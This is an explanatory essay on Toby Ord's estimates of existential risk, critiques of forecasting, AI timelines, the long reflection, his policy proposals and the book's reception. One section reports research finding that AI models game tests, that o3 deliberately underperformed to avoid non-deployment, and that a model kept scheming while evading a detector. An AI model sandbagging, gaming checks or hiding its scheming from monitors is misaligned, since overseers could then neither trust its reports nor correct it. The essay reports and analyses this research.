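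General-purpose language models have made several of Fodor's premises about the limits of AI out of date. He wrote that deep learning was specific to one task and generalised badly, had no established way of handling syntactic structure, and lacked the understanding needed for robust inference. Brain simulation is also no longer likely to produce general AI first. Fodor's complaint that deep learning needs huge amounts of data still holds, and Ord said in July 2026 that this had not improved much. But most of these premises concern whether general AI will arrive. Fodor had already given that a 50% chance, so raising it to certainty would only double his total estimate, to one in 1,000. His disagreement with Ord is mostly about power, motive and permanence.

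### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to AI takeover has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

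A good track record would not show that a forecaster estimates rare events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher on a standard measure. A test of only rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but nobody has a set of questions with known outcomes that resemble AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

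They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, but they are concerned that governments might restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people affected.

Ord defended his rough numbers by arguing that even a one in 100 risk would justify a serious effort. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he said that a 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. By the same arithmetic, Fodor's one in 2,000 would amount to four million expected deaths if the catastrophe were extinction.

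This is a good answer to Fodor, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor. They would ask why anyone should believe one in 100 rather than one in a million, which would mean only 8,000 expected deaths. Their own argument also has a gap, because a government that leaves AI alone is relying on a view of the risk too, and their objection to high estimates also applies to very low ones.

### Language models and the return of agents

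By February 2024, when Ord gave *The Precipice Revisited*, game-playing agents had been replaced at the forefront of AI by language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a vast body of human text. Ord noted that language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. A laboratory might build a safe non-agent system and use it to help control agents, or governments might ban advanced agents and allow other AI systems. Language models had also been trained on about a trillion words, much of it people judging one another's behaviour, so they already had plenty of information about human values. The remaining problem was to make AI care about those values.

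Ord also suggested that the abilities of language models might level off. Game-playing agents had moved quickly past the human level because they learned by playing against themselves. A language model learns to write as people write, which brings it quickly to the human range but does less to take it further. Ord thought that without some new approach, such systems might not surpass the best humans in each field.

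However, Ord thought the race to build advanced AI had become more dangerous. It had begun among a few fairly cautious laboratories, but their need for computing power had made them dependent on some of the world's largest companies. Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot that threatened users. But governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. Ord judged the overall picture for AI to be mixed.

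For a while, the rise of language models supported Fodor's complaint that Ord had assumed one kind of AI. That support had weakened by November 2025. Companies had started to train language models further with reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This made the models more capable and more like agents. The book had called AI the most speculative of the major risks, but in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* Ord said it was "certainly less speculative now".

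Ord compared these AI models to a clever student who cares only about marks. Some models reasoned about how the examiner would grade them, or wrote programs that passed the visible tests and did nothing else. He cited work on OpenAI's model o3 by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. When the researchers told o3 that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a task, it deliberately did badly. Researchers call it scheming when an AI system deceives people to pursue a goal that differs from theirs. OpenAI had also used a detector to try to train scheming out of a model, but the model continued to scheme, and by the end the detector found nothing.

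This evidence supports the parts of the 2020 scenario about mismatched goals and resistance to correction. It comes from tests that researchers designed to bring out such behaviour, and it does not show that a model could take over. Ord still thought AI progress might stall or alignment might turn out to be fairly easy, but he named AI as the greatest current risk, especially for this decade.

### When transformative AI might arrive

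In a March 2026 essay, Ord estimated when transformative AI would arrive. He defined it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median date was 2038, with an 80 percent chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years after the essay and about a one in five chance within five years. He argued for such "broad timelines" because well-informed experts still disagree and even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges.

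These dates are hard to reconcile with the 2020 derivation. If there is only about a 10 percent chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, the chance that it arrives within a century has risen from one in two to roughly nine in ten. With the chance that it ends in catastrophe still at one in five, the risk from AI would be 18 percent. To keep the total at one in ten, the chance of catastrophe given transformative AI would have to fall to about one in nine. Ord has not said which of the two numbers he would change. He gave no new estimate of the risk in the 2024 talk, the March 2026 essay or either interview, so one in ten remains his published figure.

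In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in ability as AI systems build better AI systems, was credible but unlikely. AI was speeding up programming, but he thought progress might also need major new ideas, which AI had not shown it could supply. Even if AI could replace every human researcher, progress might slow as improvements became harder to find. He added that a newly trained system could be extremely intelligent but still lack the experience to do senior jobs well, which could delay its effects by six months to 20 years.

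Slower self-improvement would remove some of the danger. In earlier accounts, a program rewrote its own code so quickly that people had to get its values right before starting it. In the present version, thousands of human researchers work beside AI and have time to notice problems. But Ord named four remaining dangers in his 80,000 Hours interview. Abilities could grow faster than safety research. A misaligned system could pass its goals on to the systems it helps to build. Society could miss the chance to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. And the leading company could pull far ahead of its rivals, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

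### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of these limits. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had thought a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but the model found a slightly better one using a structure from another area of mathematics. Ord was impressed, but he told Wiblin that proving statements is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting and invent new theories, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord said AI systems "haven't shown that they can do that at all", though he allowed that they might soon.

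Within months, AI systems produced much harder results. In autumn 2026 they solved several famous open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. So AI has not levelled off at the human range in mathematics. Ord's 2024 suggestion applied only if there was no new approach, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers turned out to be one. Humans had posed the questions that AI answered, so his point about choosing questions and founding new theories stands for now. The proofs are also weak evidence about how AI will do at work whose results no computer can check. Ord's example is running a café, which a system could learn in the same way only by failing at a great many real businesses. If success in mathematics carries over to AI research, his doubts about an intelligence explosion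 become weaker, because they rest largely on AI's lack of original ideas.

### Estimates by others

Several AI safety researchers gave higher figures than Ord's in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware reported the view of Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave his in the *Time* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The table compares their figures with Ord's estimate and with the median answer in a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

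| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | 10% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date given | About 50% |

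Hubinger is much more pessimistic than Ord, because he gives at least the same probability to a narrower event in a tenth of the time. Irving expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He doesn't claim that his 50 percent is precise, and uses it to express how many basic questions about AI remain open. The economist Tim Harford objects to expressing confusion as a number. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he asks ironically why people who find the question too tangled to think through don't "just make up a number".

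Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, gave no numerical estimate of the risk from AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he wrote that he had long worried more about climate change and had dismissed the risk from AI with arguments that have well-known replies. He began to study the risk after another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

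The survey comes closest to Ord's estimate in the event and period it covers, and its median is half of his. It reflects a broader group than the safety researchers, although critics point out that those who chose to answer may not be typical. Respondents answered in 2023, before reinforcement learning had turned language models into agents and before AI had settled any of the famous problems.

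## The long reflection, the policy proposals and the book's reception

Ord's plan for humanity has three stages: reach existential security, hold a long reflection on what future would be best, and then bring that future about. Security comes first because, as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, later generations can work out what an ideal world would look like, but only people living in the dangerous period can end it. He compares this to dealing with a fire. People put it out, then install alarms and sprinklers, and only then discuss what to do with everything they saved.

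### Reaching existential security

Existential security requires the total risk over humanity's future to stay small, but not to be zero, which Ord considers an impossible target. He describes that total as a budget that all generations must share. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects the book's passages on the subject, includes his worked example. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, humanity's chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90 percent.

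Ord thinks such a decline may not need ever greater effort, because institutions and habits of prudence built in one century keep working in the next, and dangerous new technologies may stop appearing if technology reaches a ceiling. This partly answers Thorstad's question about how the risk would fall. But the example starts with a risk of 1 percent, about a seventeenth of Ord's estimate for this century, and at that rate of decline the risk would take another 44 centuries to reach one in 10,000.

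### What the long reflection would involve

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement with Ord, had described the long reflection in interviews from 2018. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects these descriptions. MacAskill reasoned that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, thought slavery was justified, and that people today probably hold some moral views that are just as wrong. A civilisation that spread to the stars now would take its mistakes with it.

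In Ord's version, humanity would need to be confident about the broad shape of the future it wants, though not to have a final answer, before taking any step that could fix that future permanently, such as settling other galaxies or redesigning human biology. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue in the meantime. Ord compares the reflection to the Renaissance, which spanned several centuries and many fields, and guesses that it should take centuries or more. MacAskill spoke of 10 billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, and in another interview of perhaps a million years.

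Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers in 2020, suspected that the reflection would look more like politics than philosophy. Ord agreed that present political debate falls far short of what the reflection would need, since its conclusions should be ones that people would still accept in a thousand years. He hoped that the early discussion, mostly among philosophers and writers, could make progress before anyone had the power to act on the results and a reason to fight over them. If people's values proved irreconcilable, the aim would be the best available compromise. MacAskill suggested that different parts of civilisation might then pursue different ideals.

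AI could help, but MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred systems that supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

Each year of delay puts more galaxies beyond humanity's reach, because the universe is expanding. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would lose one part in five million of what humanity could reach, and a million years would lose 0.02 percent. Even a slightly better final choice would outweigh that loss.

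The risk that humanity runs while it waits matters more than the lost galaxies. Suppose that settling space would make humanity safe, and that until then the risk is one in 10,000 per century. Waiting ten centuries would then mean an expected loss of about 0.1 percent of the future, 5,000 times the loss from the galaxies. Ord's claim that delay loses little therefore holds only if the first stage has succeeded almost completely.

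The reflection could also reach the wrong answer. Ord does not count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would keep its potential but fail to use it, and there would be no single moment of loss. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes what may be a very large loss from the book's one-in-six estimate of existential risk.

### Would it need a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that irreversible change is normal. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would therefore mean controlling almost everything, not just the few exceptional actions that must be restrained to stop nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks an authority able to do that would amount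 to a world government.

Ord rejects a world government with a single point of control, because it could become a global tyranny or lock in bad values. He wants only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He proposed blocking only the bold steps that could settle humanity's long-term course, not every irreversible change.

This answers much of Hanson's objection, but not all of it. A few treaties might control the launch of intergalactic probes, which would take enormous resources. But Ord's examples of bold steps also include giving people the freedom to adopt new biological forms. Parents and clinics make decisions about human biology, and rules for them would have to reach into every country. A ban on bold steps also would not stop the gradual drift that Hanson describes, in which nobody makes a decision that a treaty could forbid.

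Hanson's other worry is that the reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world and come to value it, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. This is more likely under a rule Ord considers in an endnote, which would require a large supermajority for choices that close off many others. If the threshold were two-thirds, just over a third of the voters could block settlement of the stars indefinitely. Ord recognises the tension in locking in some rules to avoid locking in anything else, and he points to constitutions, which are hard but not impossible to amend.

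Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already asked whether humanity could ever reach the long reflection. Removing existential risk might require momentous and irreversible decisions, such as creating a global authority, before anyone had reflected on them. Many people would also have to give up short-term gains for thousands of years, which Stocker thought would require authoritarian institutions. One reply is that if humanity had reached existential security, it would already know how to restrain dangerous actors without tyranny. That is plausible for weapons and pathogens, but restraining people who merely want to build or settle something is a different task.

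Stocker also doubted that anyone could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum essay on MacAskill's version, similarly argues that limits on physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and to improve morally. The concern is reasonable, since the abolition of slavery and the environmental movement both grew out of changing societies. But it applies less to Ord's version, in which most of life keeps changing, than to one in which humanity stops to think.

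A commenter under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributed the dispute to values, since Hanson has little interest in making the distant future good by present standards. That may explain why he finds the idea unattractive, but it does not answer his argument about enforcement, which someone with conventional values could also make.

MacAskill has since proposed a looser goal, viatopia, which he defines as a state of society from which humanity is well placed to steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, but viatopia doesn't require humanity to hold off major steps for centuries. It could consist of low risk, a variety of moral views and good ways of making large decisions as they come up. This avoids most of Hanson's objection but gives less guidance on what anyone should refrain from doing.

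### The policy proposals

According to the book, humanity spends less than 0.001 percent of gross world product (about $900 million a year when the book came out) on work aimed specifically at reducing existential risk. At the time, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

Ord explains this neglect as a market failure. Britain has about 1 percent of the world's people, so a British government that counts only benefits to its own citizens will undervalue a reduction in global risk by a factor of 100. Governments undervalue it further because most of the people who would benefit have not been born.

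An appendix collects the book's recommendations, most of which call for research. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was cautious about policy because academics can easily propose policies that are harmful or that no government could carry out. He therefore kept mostly to modest requests. The table lists six of the recommendations.

| Risk | Proposal in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Renew New START | The US and Russia extended it in 2021; it expired in February 2026 |
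| Nuclear war | Restart the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 | No new treaty; in August 2025 Russia dropped its own voluntary limit on deploying them |
| Climate change | Bring the US back into the Paris Agreement | The US rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Engineered pandemics | Give the Biological Weapons Convention the budget and powers of its chemical counterpart, including inspections | Members agreed to one extra post in 2022 and opened talks on verification |
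| Engineered pandemics | Screen all orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens | The US issued rules for federally funded buyers in 2024, then ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |
| Unaligned AI | Foster international collaboration on safety | The Bletchley Declaration followed in 2023 but is not binding |

Ord chose the six proposals because they were realistic, but three succeeded only for a time and then lapsed or went back for revision. The nuclear and climate measures depended on who governed in Washington and Moscow, and a better argument about humanity's long-term potential would probably not have changed that.

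DNA screening shows why voluntary measures may not be enough. Companies make DNA to order from a genetic sequence that the customer sends. In 2020 only some of them checked whether the sequence came from a dangerous pathogen, so anyone with bad intentions could order from one that didn't. Ord wanted governments to regulate the industry if it did not screen every order voluntarily.

Ord also asked for more openness about accidents in laboratories with the highest biosecurity level. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking pipe at the Pirbright site in England and caused an outbreak among livestock. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and two weeks later the virus leaked again. Ord concluded that the most dangerous research should be done only in a class of laboratory that has never had an escape.

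The book's more ambitious ideas concern institutions. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord suggested reserving seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for people who represent future generations. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations, but Ord thought the post had no binding power and did not deal with existential risk. He was unsure whether such posts are a first step or a token that lets governments feel they have done enough. He also told Fitch that institutions designed never to fail might overreach and reduce humanity's potential in another way, a concern close to Hanson's.

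### What the book influenced

The clearest sign of political attention came in September 2021, when the British prime minister Boris Johnson addressed the UN General Assembly. He borrowed the book's comparison of humanity to a 16-year-old and quoted Ord's remark that it is just old enough to get into serious trouble. Johnson used the comparison to urge countries to cut emissions before the Glasgow climate summit, although climate change accounts for very little of the total risk Ord estimates.

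Ord also took his ideas to governments. He contributed an essay on existential risk to the UN Development Programme's 2020 *Human Development Report*. In June 2021 he co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It called for stronger defences against extreme risks and a government chief risk officer. Britain created a head of resilience in December 2022, but by then a House of Lords committee had also asked for a chief risk officer, so it is hard to say how much *Future Proof* contributed.

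The book's link to later events is weaker. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord listed several as signs that the world was moving in the right direction: the UN had begun to treat existential risk as a priority, The Elders (a group of former world leaders) had built their agenda around it, and Britain had held a summit on AI. In 2024 UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, which warns of existential risks by name. Nothing shows that the book caused these events. Ord's account of the surge of interest in AI begins with American controls on chip exports in October 2022, the release of ChatGPT a month later, and the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. The book helped to supply terms for discussing existential risk, but ChatGPT probably did much more to get governments to use them.

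### From research to a moratorium

The AI recommendations in 2020 were the mildest in the appendix. They called for technical research on alignment, international collaboration on safety and work on ways to govern advanced AI, but none would have stopped anyone from building it.

By July 2026 Ord wanted a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he prefers this to a pause because a moratorium stays until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it, while a pause ends by default and development resumes. He had earlier discussed what AI policy could learn from moratoria in other sciences in *Inference Scaling, AI Agents, and Moratoria*, a podcast episode by the research group Forethought.

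He argues that no one has established that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to create it, and that people who impose an enormous risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. He thinks that neither Silicon Valley nor even the West as a whole should decide before most of the world has seriously considered the question, and that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. This resembles a long reflection about a single technology. It is also easier to enforce than a full long reflection, because advanced AI needs scarce chips, and only a handful of companies make the crucial equipment for producing them.

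Ord has not decided where the line should be. It could be a ceiling on what AI systems can do, a limit on how much they may improve each year, or a cap on the computing power that goes into using AI for AI research.

A moratorium would need the United States and China to agree. Ord expects this to become easier as AI systems grow more capable, because leaders will see the danger instead of having to extrapolate, and will want to protect their own families and countries. He thinks racing to build superintelligence first is a poor alternative, because if the United States were close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to strike before it was finished.

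The argument from visible danger works only if AI progress is gradual. Ord thinks self-improving AI could make progress jump, in which case leaders would most need an agreement when they had seen the least evidence for one. He accepts that an immediate deal on self-improving AI may be harder to reach.

He thinks many people have given up on verification after less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, the superpowers wanted to cut the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Someone proposed sawing the planes in half and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side could see them from the air. Rival countries could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, allow inspections, or use chips that report their location. The bomber example shows that clever solutions exist, but chips are harder to count. Bombers are large and each side knew roughly how many the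 other had, whereas Ord notes that nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China.

Ord also considers moral norms important. Around 1900, many intellectuals assumed that people would breed or engineer better humans once they knew how. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but almost nobody uses it, mainly because people think it would be wrong. Ord would like a similar norm against AI research that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. Current models work through problems in written language, which lets researchers check their reasoning. Ord believes that research that gives this up for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done. AI companies already seem reluctant to do it. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a more capable AI system gives a company or an army a quick advantage over its rivals, while a cloned child does not.

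Ord grants that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a political backlash, chips could pile up while it lasted, and many companies could end up just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it was lifted. Limits on chipmaking equipment would reduce the build-up of chips. Ord also sees a chance that a long moratorium would come to seem normal and discourage investors, which would make it easier to keep. Hanson feared that people would get used to the long reflection in the same way, but for a moratorium this is an advantage, provided that humanity can still lift it if the case for doing so becomes strong.

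### Reviews and political criticism

The book's timing helped its reception in the press. *The New Yorker* wrote in April 2020 that it seemed made for the moment, and that its case for why humanity deserves saving might be even more arresting than its list of catastrophes. Tom Chivers, in *The Spectator*, praised Ord for answering counterarguments in advance. Bryan Appleyard, in *The Sunday Times*, called Ord's treatment of the science exemplary but was sceptical of some of the moral philosophy, and doubted that the book could turn humanity away from self-destruction.

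Jim Holt discussed the book's moral philosophy at length in *The New York Review of Books* in 2021. He asked why extinction should be bad beyond the harm to people alive at the time, since people who never exist cannot miss anything. Ord's appeals to the past and to humanity's place in the universe are meant for readers who share this doubt, though they do not support stakes as large as the argument from trillions of future lives does.

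In a review also titled *The Precipice*, Bellato, a Brazilian writer from outside effective altruism, found the book surprisingly sober about most risks but thought Ord tended to mystify AI. Bellato also took from the book that extinction is infinitely worse than all other tragedies, and that wars, genocides and slavery are small beside an existential catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar implication in *Book Review*, where he wondered whether the importance of the future should outweigh every competing consideration, such as keeping the economy strong.

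The philosopher Émile Torres built a political attack on longtermism around this implication in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021. Torres argued that if what matters most is humanity's potential over millions of years, then any disaster that humanity survives looks minor, and people with power could justify terrible acts as necessary to protect the future. Ord rejects both conclusions. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he does not want people to stop working on short-term ways to help others, and the book warns readers never to feel licensed to do whatever it takes. Torres's charge is therefore unfair as a description of what Ord recommends. But readers as friendly as Bellato took the comparison with genocide from the book without prompting from its critics, so there is a real danger that others will misuse the argument.

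Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its leading definitions of existential risk build in a contested ideal of a vast, technologically advanced future, and that a small, unrepresentative group was deciding which risks count. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from that ideal and to give the public a say in which risks are acceptable.

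Ord can reply that the long reflection leaves the choice of ideal to humanity as a whole. This is only a partial defence, because under his definition the loss of a vast future is already the worst thing that could happen, and the public has not been asked about that either. He has moved towards his critics on who should decide. In the 2020 appendix he asked experts to explore how to govern advanced AI, but in 2026 he argued that nobody should build superintelligence without the support of at least half of humanity.
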